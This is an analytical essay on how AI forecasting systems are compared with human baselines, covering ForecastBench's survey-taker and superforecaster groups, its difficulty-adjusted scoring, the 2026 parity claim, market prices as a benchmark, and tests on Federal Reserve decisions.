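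Until a market question resolves, ForecastBench scores forecasts against the crowd's latest forecast instead of an outcome. According to Dominus, only 57 of the human set's market questions had resolved by August 2026, so at least 19 of the 76 scores in the paper were probably based on the crowd's forecast. This method rewards people for staying close to the crowd, whose forecast they had just seen. In an earlier draft of the paper, the public scored slightly better than the superforecasters on market questions (0.048 to 0.051). In the published version, the superforecasters scored better (0.074 to 0.089), most likely because real outcomes had replaced some of the crowd forecasts.

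The researchers also estimated how people would have done on the paired questions by multiplying each group's probabilities for the two parts. This ignores any connection between the parts, such as the one between a recession and a stock market record, which puts people at a disadvantage. Both groups still beat the best model, GPT-4o, when these questions were included. The superforecasters scored 0.076, the public 0.096 and GPT-4o 0.130. The models therefore roughly matched the public in 2024 only on single questions.

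### From second place to 22nd

The public median ranked second in 2024, behind the superforecasters and just ahead of Claude. By October 2025 it had dropped to 22nd, as Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger report in *How well can large language models predict the future?* They call this a significant milestone and conclude that leading AI systems now forecast better than non-expert humans.

Newer models had overtaken the public, whose forecasts in the ranking still dated from July 2024. But the institute changed its scoring method in the same update. Newer models had answered different questions from the people, so it replaced plain Brier scores with ones adjusted for each question's difficulty. It also split the ranking in two. In the main one, called Tournament, models can use tools and are given the current market forecast.

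Bastani and colleagues don't separate the effect of these changes from that of better models. Better models are probably the main cause, because the best model of 2024 was only 0.001 behind the public, and the researchers estimate that the best models improve by about 0.016 a year on the new scale.

A drop of twenty places is also less dramatic than it sounds, because a ranking position depends on how many entries there are, and one model can have several. Claude 3.5 Sonnet took three of the top six places in 2024 with different prompts. The gap in scores would be more informative, but Bastani and colleagues give no new score for the public. The superforecasters' new score of 0.081 still put them first, ahead of GPT-4.5 with 0.101.

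### What it means to beat this public

The difference between the two human groups can't be attributed to forecasting skill alone. The superforecasters' Brier score was 21% lower than the public's, but they also had nine days instead of an hour, a guaranteed payment 67 times as large, and a bonus for being right. The public's main survey paid $10 regardless of how carefully people answered. The superforecasters could also learn from each other. Teams in the Good Judgment Project had a 23% advantage, which is about the size of the whole gap here, although a few days of online discussion would probably help less than months on a team.

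One difference favored the public, because a median of 49 answers is less affected by individual mistakes than a median of eight. If people's errors were independent, the random error in the larger group's median would be about two and a half times smaller. Errors that most people share don't cancel out, however many people answer. Karger and colleagues did not give any ordinary participants nine days and $1,000, or any superforecasters a one-hour survey, so nobody can tell from their data how much of the gap comes from skill.

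The sample was not typical of the public in any one country, either. Three quarters of participants were under 35. About 31% lived in South Africa and 15% in the United States, while many questions concerned American economic data, companies and politics. Bastani and colleagues call the group the "educated public", but the demographic tables in the original paper, which cover age, gender, ethnicity and country, do not include education.

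"AI beats the public" therefore means that a system is more accurate than the median answer of about 49 survey takers who each spent a few minutes on the question in July 2024. In one way this is harder than beating an average person, because the median combines many people's answers. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement thought it unfair to compare a single model with the median of a crowd of superforecasters. That objection applies more strongly to the public's median, which combines six times as many answers.

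The earlier draft of Karger and colleagues' paper wrongly described 0.107 as the score of "the median public survey participant", when it was the score of the median forecast. The median participant would almost certainly have scored worse, but the paper gives no individual scores.

In another way, the test is easier than it sounds. Beating these people shows that an AI system can replace a quick, cheap poll, but it is much weaker evidence that the system can beat non-experts who care about a question.

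The superforecaster baseline may soon be out of date. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute announced a new superforecaster round for the fall but did not list a new public survey among its planned changes.

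## The 2026 parity claim against the 2024 superforecasters

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI models had "likely reached parity with superforecasters" on ForecastBench. The comparison group was the 39 superforecasters who had answered the benchmark's questions in July 2024. The institute promised a new superforecaster round for fall 2026 but had published no results by early December, so the claim still rests on the 2024 forecasts.

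### What the institute claimed

According to the institute, several systems on ForecastBench's Tournament leaderboard are "statistically indistinguishable from superforecaster-level accuracy". The institute used a bootstrap, a resampling method, to test the hypothesis that each system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for the leading system, from Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

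A p-value of 0.41 means that if the two sides were equally accurate, chance would produce a superforecaster lead at least this large about 41% of the time. The results therefore give little reason to think that superforecasters are better than Cassi's system, but they don't show that the two are equally good. The superforecasters still ranked first overall in early July, according to *AI reaches human superforecaster range* (2026) by Lightning Rod, a company with its own entry.

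This was still a real change since the spring. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) reproduces an April leaderboard snapshot that lists the superforecasters as better than each of the five leading AI systems.

The institute also reported that Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecaster median on market questions, though it noted in a footnote that an anonymous entry had done so too. It considers market questions the better test of human-like skill because they often require judgment about one-off events, while forecasters can do well on dataset questions by looking up figures and base rates. AI systems had matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May. By July, 17 entries ranked above them on a preliminary leaderboard that scores only dataset questions.

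The institute warned that the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation from 2024 that gets less reliable with time, and that the results could change as more questions resolve. It also said that many of the confidence intervals overlap substantially, which fits parity better than AI superiority.

Not all later accounts kept this caution. In August, Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, explained in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that parity here meant "statistically indistinguishable". By November, Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, cited the announcement as evidence that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions. The word "beat" may come from a Metaculus contest that Alexander also cites, since the institute's announcement doesn't support it for forecasting overall.

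Parity came earlier than the institute had projected. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues fitted a straight line to the best models' scores and found that it would reach the superforecasters' score in November 2026. By March 2026, the projected date had moved to 2027. The July announcement came before both dates partly because systems had improved and partly because it used an easier standard. The projections were for equal scores, whereas a system can be statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters while still scoring somewhat worse.

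### Comparing forecasters who share no questions

The latest AI systems have not answered any of the questions that the superforecasters answered, as Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds acknowledged in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (January 2026). A difference in raw Brier scores would therefore largely reflect the difference between the question sets. In Murphy's tests of forecasting systems, question difficulty accounted for 62% of the variation in performance.

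ForecastBench deals with this by subtracting an estimate of each question's difficulty. Murphy takes the formula from the methodology report by Kučinskas, Bastani and Karger:

adjusted Brier score = b − γ + γ̄

Here b is the forecaster's ordinary Brier score on a question, γ is the question's estimated difficulty, and γ̄ is the average difficulty across a reference set of questions. Subtracting γ makes a bad score on a hard question count less against the forecaster. Adding γ̄ returns the result to the usual Brier scale.

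For a market question, the difficulty γ is the Brier score of the market price or crowd forecast on the day the forecasts were due. If the price was 70% and the event happened, γ is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. A forecaster who said 80% has a Brier score of 0.04, which is 0.05 better than the market's.

Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty with a two-way fixed effects model. The standard form of such a model is:

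b_ij = α_i + γ_j + ε_ij

where b_ij is forecaster i's Brier score on question j, α_i is how badly that forecaster does in general, γ_j is how hard the question is, and ε_ij is whatever the other two terms leave unexplained. Fitting the model to everyone's scores at once gives an estimate of each question's difficulty. Two forecasters with no questions in common can then be compared, as long as other forecasters connect them.

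In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues said that GPT-4.5's standing against the superforecasters was "fully extrapolated through intermediate models". An example with invented numbers shows what they meant. Suppose the superforecasters score 0.12 on a set of questions and an older AI model scores 0.15. On a later set, the older model scores 0.18 and a newer one scores 0.16. Because the older model did 0.03 worse on the later set, the method treats those questions as 0.03 harder. It subtracts 0.03 from the newer model's score, which gives 0.13 and places that model just behind the superforecasters.

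The method assumes that a hard question adds the same amount to everyone's score. If the later questions were hard for the older model but easy for people, perhaps because they depended on recent news, the adjustment would be wrong for people.

It also assumes that the connecting models stay equally good. Models have less information about current events as their training data ages. In the example, the older model might have done worse on the later set because it was out of date, not because the questions were harder. The newer model would then get 0.03 too much credit, an error that would favor new AI systems over the 2024 superforecasters.

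According to Dominus, the institute limits the problem by excluding models from the difficulty estimates once they are more than a year past their training cutoff. Dataset questions also include the current value of the quantity being forecast, which helps older models keep up. But the one-year limit makes the chain longer. Any model that made forecasts in July 2024 had an earlier training cutoff, so it was excluded by July 2025. Connecting the superforecasters to a spring 2026 system therefore takes at least two intermediate models, and each link adds some error.

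The institute tested its method on simulated data, where the true ranking of forecasters is known. According to Dominus, the adjusted scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for ordinary Brier scores and 0.81 for Metaculus's peer score. The adjustment is clearly much better than none, but a high correlation across the whole field doesn't guarantee that the method can rank the top two correctly, and the parity claim depends on small differences at the top.

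### The 57 market questions

The comparison on market questions is simpler, because the market itself provides the link between 2024 and 2026. Dominus worked through the superforecasters' score using the benchmark's public data from August 2026. Of the market questions they had answered, 57 had resolved. Their average Brier score on these was 0.0830, and the market's was 0.1003:

0.0830 − 0.1003 = −0.0173

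The negative number means the superforecasters were more accurate than the market. These 57 questions count for as much in their overall score as 521 results on dataset questions.

The figure of −0.0173 should hardly change unless more of the 2024 questions resolve, because the forecasts and market prices are final. Yet the superforecasters' published score on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August (higher is better).

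The published score is a Brier Index, which the institute adopted in March 2026 because few people have an intuitive sense of Brier scores. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define it as:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √average Brier score)

A perfect forecaster scores 100 on the index, and someone who always says 50% scores 50. The index isn't the percentage of correct answers. A forecaster who said 51% for every event that happened and 49% for every event that didn't would be on the right side of 50% every time but score only 51.

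To calculate the index, the institute first adds back the average difficulty of market questions on the benchmark. Dominus estimates that this average was 0.056 in April. By August it was 0.077, because the questions that resolved in the meantime were harder for the markets. The superforecasters' adjusted score therefore rose from 0.056 − 0.017 = 0.039 to 0.077 − 0.017 = 0.060, and their index fell by 4.7 points.

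The new average applies to every system on the leaderboard, so it can't change the rankings on market questions, but it does make comparing scores from different dates misleading. The table shows the superforecasters and two Cassi systems on both scales. Four of the index values are published, and the two marked with an asterisk are calculated from the same figures.

| | Brier score minus the market's | Index on April's scale | Index on August's scale |
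|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | −0.017 | 80.3 | 75.6 |
| Cassi, older system | +0.002 | 75.8 | 71.8* |
| Cassi, May 2026 system | −0.022 | 81.5* | 76.6 |

Cassi went from slightly worse than the market to better than it, while the superforecasters stayed at the same level. Someone who saw only the published numbers, in which Cassi's best score rose from 75.8 to 76.6, might conclude that Cassi had barely improved and that the superforecasters had got worse.

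The same problem affects a comparison in Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, from April. The company converted the indexes of 80.3 and 75.8 back into Brier scores of 0.039 and 0.059 and said that the best AI's error was about 50% larger. The conversion is right, but the percentage depends on the average difficulty that the institute was adding at the time. With August's average, the difference between the same forecasts would have been about 33%.

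Cassi's lead over the superforecasters on market questions is about 0.005 in Brier terms, which is very small compared with the uncertainty. Dominus estimates that the superforecasters beat the market by 0.002 to 0.035 and Cassi beat it by 0.006 to 0.040 (95% confidence intervals). If the two results are treated as independent, since the two sides answered different questions, the rough interval for the difference runs from Cassi being better by 0.029 to the superforecasters being better by 0.020. Cassi did rank higher, as the institute said, but the ranking is almost no evidence that it forecasts these questions better.

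Using the market as a link also assumes that markets were as accurate in 2024 as in 2026. If they have become more accurate, perhaps because AI systems now trade on them, beating them by a given amount has become harder and the method understates AI skill. If the newer questions come from markets with few traders, the method overstates it.

Dominus found, across 423,396 forecasts, that beating the market is easier on questions that are hard for the market, which contradicts another of the comparison's assumptions. When the market's Brier score rises by 0.10, the average forecaster's rises by only about 0.07. The superforecasters' questions were harder than average for the market (a Brier score of 0.100 against 0.077), which could have made them look better than they were. But the effect is much weaker among strong forecasters, and the superforecasters' questions were not concentrated where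 the effect matters most. Correcting for it would change their score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179, slightly in their favor.

The difference in time span is harder to correct for. The superforecasters' 57 questions had two years to resolve. The Cassi system that ranked above them dates from May 2026, judging by its name, so by mid-August its score could include only questions that had resolved within about three months. An AI system could match superforecasters over three months and do worse over a year without this showing in these scores.

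### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment replied to the announcement eight days later. It sells superforecasters' forecasts to governments and companies, and its critiques of ForecastBench from earlier in the year end with advertisements for that service. But it has also called the benchmark a serious research project and praised the institute for being open about its limits, and its objections deserve an answer on their merits.

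Its main objection is that the institute compares AI systems that keep improving with "a frozen human baseline" from 2024. The age of the forecasts matters because they can be compared with new ones only through the adjustments described above, which the institute agrees become less reliable with time. Superforecasters themselves probably haven't become much better or worse in two years, although some may now use AI to help them. A new round is the obvious remedy.

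Good Judgment also objects to the lack of teamwork and updating, although the 2024 study did have a group stage. The ban on revising forecasts after the deadline applies to AI systems too, so it doesn't obviously favor either side, but it leaves untested a skill that matters in practice.

The size of the group is a better argument. Good Judgment said in its April critique that even a basic commission uses at least 16 superforecasters per question, twice the 2024 average, and combines their answers in a more structured way. A larger team would probably have been somewhat more accurate. But AI entries now benefit from combining forecasts too. xAI averaged eight forecasts from its Grok model for its late 2025 entry, and Cassi combined forecasts from different models.

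Good Judgment also objects that AI developers now know how the dataset questions work and which databases they come from, so they can prepare for them, whereas the superforecasters first saw them in 2024. This seems right, since the templates and sources are public and a company could build tools for each database. Such tools would improve a system's forecasts of those series, but the improvement might not carry over to anything else. The institute plans to update the dataset questions and to add quantile questions, which ask for a range of values instead of a yes-or-no probability and are closer to what Good Judgment says its clients need.

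The company also says that AI has not equaled superforecasters in its client work, but concedes that the sample is small and gives no figures. For outside support it pointed to Metaculus, whose Pros had by then beaten AI systems in every quarterly contest "by a large margin". That evidence has since weakened. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the Pros led a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question in that summer's contest (p = 0.935). The Pros and the bots answered the same questions in the same season, so the result doesn't depend on extrapolating from 2024. This makes it less likely that the frozen baseline alone explains the near-parity on ForecastBench.

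### Luck from many entries

Some superforecasters had raised another objection before the announcement. In February 2026 the institute published a survey that asked when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030, and the median member of the public 2033. But some of the superforecasters thought the benchmark's design made an early win likely whether or not AI was really better. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes one of them: "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance."

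Comparing the best of many AI entries with the superforecasters' single score favors the AI systems. AI developers can enter new systems every two weeks, and by August 2026 Dominus counted 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions. Suppose ten AI systems are all truly worse than the superforecasters by one standard error, the typical size of a chance difference. Each would still have about a 16% chance of scoring higher. If their luck were independent, the chance that at least one of them did would be over 80%.

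AI systems that enter in the same round answer the same questions, so their luck isn't independent, and a lucky winner is less likely than calculated. But the superforecasters' luck affects every comparison. Luck on their 57 market questions could have made the target easier or harder for every AI system since 2024, and adding more systems can't average this out.

Dominus tested whether each of the 527 entries had beaten the market. After a correction for multiple tests that limits the expected share of false discoveries, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. Only Cassi's May system and the superforecasters came close. Without the correction, their p-values are 0.004 and 0.017, which would both be significant at the usual 0.05 level if each entry had been tested alone.

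Dominus argues that no correction is needed for the superforecasters and Cassi's system, because the institute and Good Judgment had already named them. This is right for the superforecasters, whom the institute chose before they had made any forecasts. It is much less convincing for Cassi's system, which the institute singled out because it topped the leaderboard. Many of the results that put it there are also in Dominus's test, so only questions that resolved after the announcement would be a fresh test of whether its lead was luck.

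The institute's main protection against luck is to wait 50 days before adding a new system to the Tournament leaderboard, so that more questions can resolve. Dominus reports that, in the institute's own analysis, only about 70% of the systems in the top quarter on market questions after 50 days stayed there.

Results on the preliminary leaderboard appear after about ten days and can be less stable. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind systems ranked above the superforecasters there, but by mid-April only one still did. Good Judgment called this "noise in a small sample", and it was probably right. By July, however, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters. These are far from 17 independent results, because three came from one company, Torchcast, and the entries shared many questions. Even so, luck alone is a less likely explanation for 17 entries than for the four in March. It is also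 unlikely to explain why systems from three developers came close to the superforecasters on the Tournament leaderboard.

### What a new round could settle

If superforecasters and current AI systems answer the same questions on the same day, nobody will need to estimate how hard the 2024 questions were. If the institute also says in advance which entries it will compare, AI developers can't pick their best system after seeing the results.

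Good Judgment expects that repeating the 2024 design would "merely reset the clock" on the underlying flaw. It would prefer an open contest in which people and AI systems update their forecasts over time on questions nominated by public and private decision-makers. That would better test forecasting as the company practices it, but it would cost much more because the superforecasters would have to follow every question until it resolved.

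Even a well-designed round may not show whether superforecasters or an AI system forecast market questions better. If the difference between their scores varies from question to question roughly as much as the difference between the superforecasters and the market did, a round with 90 market questions, as in 2024, could detect only a lead larger than about 0.013. Cassi's lead in August was 0.005. The institute would also have to wait for all 90 questions to resolve, and 33 of the questions from 2024 were still open two years later.

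## Market prices as the human comparison

Some comparisons measure AI against prediction market prices instead of a panel of forecasters. Prices are free to collect and exist for thousands of questions. They are also usually hard to beat, so beating them means more than beating survey takers. But this baseline's members are the hardest to describe, because outsiders can't tell which traders set a given price or how many of them were human.

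### How a price becomes a forecast

On a typical market, a contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the event has a 70% chance expects to gain 10 cents on each contract bought at 60 cents, and their buying pushes the price up. Someone who thinks the chance is 50% will sell and push it down. In a standard model, where every trader bets to maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth, the price settles at the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their money:

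price = (w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Here w is a trader's wealth and q is the probability that trader gives the event. If a trader with $900 believes 60% and a trader with $100 believes 90%, the price will be 63 cents, whereas a plain average of their beliefs would be 75%. Real traders don't follow this rule exactly. People who feel sure often stake a larger share of their money, so the price depends on confidence as well as wealth.

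Market prices also change constantly. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a market on whether the AI model Grok 4 would be released before the end of 2025. The price jumped to between 95 and 99 cents when Elon Musk announced on June 27 that the release would follow just after July 4. The superforecasters in ForecastBench's 2024 study couldn't revise their answers after the deadline, but an AI system compared with a live price is measured against a forecast that can reflect that morning's news.

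A market price is a stronger baseline when the market is more liquid, which roughly means that people trade more. If only 200 contracts are on offer, correcting a price that is five cents off earns $10, and the error may last for weeks because the profit is too small to attract traders. In a busy market, correcting the same error could earn thousands of dollars, so someone usually does. Some "market" forecasts don't involve real money. Of ForecastBench's four sources, Polymarket uses real money and Manifold uses play money, while Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative collect forecasts instead of trades.

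Some traders are now AI systems, so a system that matches the market may partly be matching other AI systems. Alur and colleagues note that forecasting in financial markets could get harder if good AI forecasters become widely available. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten went further, arguing that if superforecasters were as good as claimed, everyone would use them and nobody could beat the market that way. That argument is too strong for small markets, where there is little money to be made. In busy markets, though, an AI system that improves only as fast as its rivals may never beat the market price, however good it becomes.

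### The AIA Forecaster

The AIA Forecaster comes from an AI lab at the hedge fund Bridgewater. Ten AI agents separately search the news and make a forecast. A supervising agent then runs more searches to settle any disagreements between them and produces one probability, which the system pushes toward 0 or 1 with Platt scaling. Alur and colleagues compared the system's scores with those of several human baselines (lower scores are better).

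| Questions | Human baseline | Baseline's Brier score | AIA Forecaster's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, July 2024 (498) | Public median | 0.145 | 0.108 |
| ForecastBench, July 2024 (498) | Superforecaster median | 0.111 | 0.108 |
| ForecastBench, market questions only (76) | Superforecaster median | 0.074 | 0.075 |
| ForecastBench, market questions only (76) | Market price or crowd forecast | 0.096 | 0.075 |
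| Liquid markets (1,610) | Market price | 0.111 | 0.126 |
| Live markets (64) | Market price | 0.111 | 0.100 |

The abstract says that the system performs as well as superforecasters and that it does worse than the market consensus on liquid markets. Both statements fit the results, but quoting only the first would make the system seem considerably better than quoting only the second.

The comparison with superforecasters has an advantage over the institute's July 2026 claim because the system and the people answered the same questions, so nobody had to estimate how hard each set was. The system's lead of 0.0034 was not statistically significant (p = 0.15), and it depends on how the questions are weighted. Alur and colleagues counted each of the 498 results equally, of which 422 were on dataset questions and 76 on market questions. If the two types had equal weight, as on ForecastBench itself,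 the lead would shrink to about 0.0015.

This was a backtest, so the system could have found the answers in its searches. Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of search results contained later information. When they replaced the forecast with 50% on every question that had at least five suspicious results, the system's score worsened by only 0.0007. Their automatic check missed 9 of the 25 leaks in a sample they checked by hand, so these figures probably understate the problem. But leakage would have to be several times worse than they found to explain the system's whole lead.

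Alur and colleagues considered ForecastBench relatively easy, so they built a harder set from 322 markets on politics, economics and technology that resolved between April 2 and May 23, 2025. The system forecast each market as of five different dates, which gave 1,610 forecasts. On this set, the market price was more accurate than the system by 0.015.

The paper describes the system as lagging "slightly", but the gap is more than four times as large as the system's lead over the superforecasters. The p-value of 0.057 is just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and it is probably too low because the test treats the 1,610 forecasts as independent even though there are five for each market. The market price was probably more accurate on these questions, but the evidence is weaker than the number of forecasts suggests.

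The markets were not very liquid. To be included, a market had to stay open for at least a week and trade at least 5,000 contracts over its whole life. If each contract paid $1, as is usual, 5,000 contracts could pay out no more than $5,000. For markets open three months or less, one of the five forecast dates was the day the market opened, when few people could have traded. A stricter filter would probably have strengthened the human baseline and widened the AI's loss to it.

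On ForecastBench's 76 market questions, the same system easily beat the market, by about 0.021. But the market price used for comparison was the one in the prompt, which was more than a week old, and the system could search for more recent news. Some of the prices came from play-money markets or unpaid crowds. The system also saw the price before it answered. Without the price, it scored 0.085, which was still better than the market but worse than the superforecasters' 0.074. The market was therefore a weak baseline in this test, though it was a strong one in the other.

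Alur and colleagues also tested the system on live markets in August 2025. On the 64 that had closed by August 26, the system scored 0.100 and the market 0.111. The researchers say the sample is too small to separate the two. If the differences varied as much from question to question as they did on the larger set, the standard error would be at least 0.04, nearly four times the system's lead.

Alur and colleagues scored the system on 1,750 forecasts for markets that were still open, using the market price in place of an outcome. It got 0.052, which means its forecasts were typically about 23 percentage points away from the price. This method treats the price as the truth, so it can't show an AI system beating the market. The size of the gap does show that the system wasn't copying the price, and the researchers had also blocked it from visiting the main prediction market sites.

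A system that forecasts less accurately than the market may still add information that traders have missed. On the 1,610 forecasts from liquid markets, a weighted average of the market price (two thirds) and the AI forecast (one third) scored 0.106, better than either alone.

One other model, OpenAI's OSS-120b, appeared to beat the market on this set, scoring 0.108 against 0.111 for the market price. But 17% of its news searches had returned information from after the forecast date, which affected more than half of the questions. Alur and colleagues called the result a mirage and didn't count it.

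### Systems that repeat the price

On ForecastBench's Tournament leaderboard, forecasters get the market price along with the question. An AI system can therefore do well on market questions by repeating the price, and some do. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues reported that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it had seen. It gave the exact market price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median distance from the price was half a percentage point. GPT-4.5 was then the best model on market questions, ahead of several newer ones. Bastani and colleagues say that copying works because markets are accurate, but "reveals little about underlying capabilities".

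Any competent forecaster will agree with the price to some extent because, according to Dominus, it is within five percentage points of 0% or 100% on half of the benchmark's market questions. But a correlation of 0.994 means that the price accounts for nearly 99% of the variation in GPT-4.5's forecasts. It is hard to see how a model could get that close without relying almost entirely on the price.

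As part of the benchmark, the institute runs its own models twice on the same questions, once with the market price and once without. Dominus compared 2,916 of these pairs from 30 runs. Without the price, the models' median score on the Brier Index was 51.5, barely better than the 50 they would get by always answering 50%. With the price, the median was 68.1. Most of the models' gain over 50 on market questions therefore comes from the traders and forecasters who set the price.

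Dominus, who writes under a pseudonym, proposed that the leaderboard show what a forecaster would score by submitting the price unchanged. Since the benchmark subtracts the market's own Brier score on each question, someone who submits the market price from the day forecasts are due has an adjusted score of exactly zero. Adding back the average difficulty in August 2026, 0.0769, gives their score on the index:

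100 × (1 − √0.0769) = 72.3

But forecasters see an older price, usually from ten days before the due date. On 3,175 resolved questions where Dominus had both, the older price scored 0.0843 and the newer one 0.0767. The older price was therefore worse by 0.0076, which lowers the reference line:

100 × (1 − √(0.0769 + 0.0076)) = 70.93

A system that scores below 70.93 would have scored higher by repeating the market price in its prompt. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored 70.93 or lower. The institute's own models scored only 68.1, even when they were given the price. Alur and colleagues had found much the same on the 2024 questions, using a measure on which lower scores are better. The best AI system in the original ForecastBench study scored about 0.109, while the price alone scored 0.096.

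Unlike these index scores, Dominus's significance tests account for chance. They put 442 of 527 entries below the market and none above it. Dominus says the tests compare entries with the price that forecasters "were shown", but they used the price from the due date, which was more accurate and which no forecaster received in the prompt.

That makes the headline too strong in both directions. Some of the 442 may not have been significantly worse than the older price, and some entries that only tied with the newer price may have beaten the older one. On the leaderboard, 34 entries were above the newer price and 69 were above the older one. The newer price is still a reasonable standard for AI systems that can search the web, and the institute told Dominus it uses that price for this reason. But comparing a system with the newer price doesn't test whether the system added anything to what was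 in its prompt.

Cassi's May 2026 system and the superforecasters beat the newer price before the correction for multiple tests, but Dominus points out that chance would produce about two such results. An uncorrected test found 437 entries clearly worse than the market. If the remaining 90 were all as good as the market, about two would appear significantly better by chance.

Dominus is a pseudonym, but this matters less because the institute's data and reports support the main inputs to the analysis. Bastani and colleagues confirm that the prices are typically ten days old and that the market's Brier score sets the difficulty of market questions. The average difficulty of 0.0769 comes from the institute's daily files, and putting it into the formula reproduces the superforecasters' published score of 75.6. The 527 significance tests are Dominus's own work, published with the code.

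Good Judgment complained in July that nobody had explored whether the top systems forecast independently or just aggregate market prices "with extra steps". In Dominus's data, one anonymous system among the top 30 entries was within half a percentage point of a market price on 67% of its forecasts, and another was on 58%. This doesn't prove that they copied prices, since their developers haven't published the prompts. Copying can't fully explain the 76.6 scored by Cassi's system, because a perfect copy of even the newer price would have scored only 72.3.

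The superforecasters and the AI systems both had the market price, so their scores on market questions measure the price plus whatever they added to it. The superforecasters do seem to have improved on the price. They led the newer price by 0.017, and Alur and colleagues' figures put them 0.022 ahead of the price in the prompt on 76 questions (p = 0.07). So an AI system that matches superforecasters on these questions matches a fairly small improvement on a number that both already had. These scores don't show how either would do on questions with no market, which include many that governments and companies care about.

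### Federal Reserve decisions

In July 2026 the Financial Times compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. The fullest account comes from Good Judgment, whose forecasters were in the test. It says the newspaper ran the AI on past decisions from November 2024 onward, with controls to keep it from knowing the outcomes. The AI matched the market. The Financial Times concluded that the AI "at least does not perform worse" but "does not yet possess the judgment to see where the market errs".

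The newspaper's columnist Tim Harford later gave the same verdict in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026), writing that AI systems don't beat the market on interest rate decisions, "although they're no worse". He is probably referring to the same test rather than adding a second piece of evidence.

The AI system's explanations suggest that it tied with the market because it based its forecasts on market prices. For the April 2026 meeting, it wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". A week before the September 2025 meeting, it named two of them, Polymarket and CME FedWatch (which converts the prices of interest rate futures into probabilities). A forecaster that adjusts the market price only slightly will nearly always score about the same as the market.

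Those two trackers may also amount to one source. In *Superforecasting the Fed*, Good Judgment says that Polymarket simply followed futures prices before the Fed's December 2025 meeting. If that is generally true, a system gets little more information from consulting both than from consulting one, and a forecaster who beats both should be credited with only one win.

Good Judgment says that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on Fed decisions. In its example from September 2025, they gave a rate cut a 100% chance, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was below 90%. They were right, but the difference in scores is small. When the event happens, a forecast of 100% scores 0, one of 92% scores 0.006 and one of 88% scores 0.014. A single wrong forecast at 100% would have scored 1, a penalty larger than the combined advantage from a hundred wins of this size over the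 market.

The Financial Times has compared superforecasters with futures over a longer period. According to Good Judgment's *Featured > Alternative data*, the newspaper found superforecasters 30% more accurate on average in 2024–2025 and considered their lead "less fluky as time goes on". In an update that Good Judgment quotes in *Featured > Monetary Policy Radar*, the newspaper found them still ahead. This is better evidence than a few chosen meetings, since the newspaper did the tracking and has no obvious stake in the result.

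Percentage differences between Brier scores can be misleadingly large when everyone is nearly certain. If one forecaster gives an event a 95% chance, another gives it 93%, and the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.0025 and 0.0049. The first could claim to be almost twice as accurate based on a difference of two percentage points.

There are also very few decisions to test on. The Fed holds eight scheduled meetings a year, so a test that starts in November 2024 and appears in July 2026 can cover only about 14 of them. For its own comparison with Polymarket, *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim*, Good Judgment had to combine four central banks to get 25 meetings.

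With so few decisions, one surprise can determine the result. Fortune (2026) reports on a study that found Kalshi, a US prediction market, more accurate than other forecasters at predicting Fed decisions. Katz, one of the researchers, attributes much of Kalshi's advantage to September 2024, when the Fed cut rates by half a percentage point. Kalshi's traders had given more weight to the larger cut, while other forecasters were divided. It was the only decision in the period that those forecasters got wrong. The Financial Times test starts with the meeting after that one, so it excludes the decision that contributed most to the accuracy gap in the Kalshi study.

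A backtest on economic data also risks leakage, since models have been trained on a great deal of text about past rate decisions. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) developed checks for whether a model's accuracy on past macroeconomic data can be trusted. Leakage would have helped the AI, so it can't explain why the AI only tied with the market, but without it the AI might have done worse.

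Good Judgment draws a stronger conclusion than the test supports. It says that an AI anchored to market trackers "structurally cannot" resist when traders overreact to news. It cites the Silicon Valley Bank collapse in 2023, when futures swung toward no further rate rises, while superforecasters barely changed their forecasts and turned out to be right. But a forecaster can consult the market without following it. Superforecasters on ForecastBench also started from the market price and still improved on it. An AI system could in principle do the same, though the newspaper's test suggests that this one didn't.

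### Single predictions and trading profits

Companies that sell AI forecasts often point to a time they beat the market. The Financial Times' *Is the world becoming more predictable?* describes a system called Vico, which by February 19 gave an 89% chance that the US would attack Iran by March 31. Polymarket put the chance at 63.5%, and the US attacked on February 28.

This is one event, and the account presents it as a highlight. Even if Polymarket's 63.5% had been exactly right given what anyone could know on February 19, any forecaster who gave a higher number would have looked better than the market 63.5% of the time. Vico also claims an overall Brier score below 0.15 and says this is better than all but the best superforecasters. The score can't support that comparison without the questions behind it. GPT-4o also scored below 0.15, at 0.149, on the liquid markets that Alur and colleagues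 used, but the market price did better, at 0.111.

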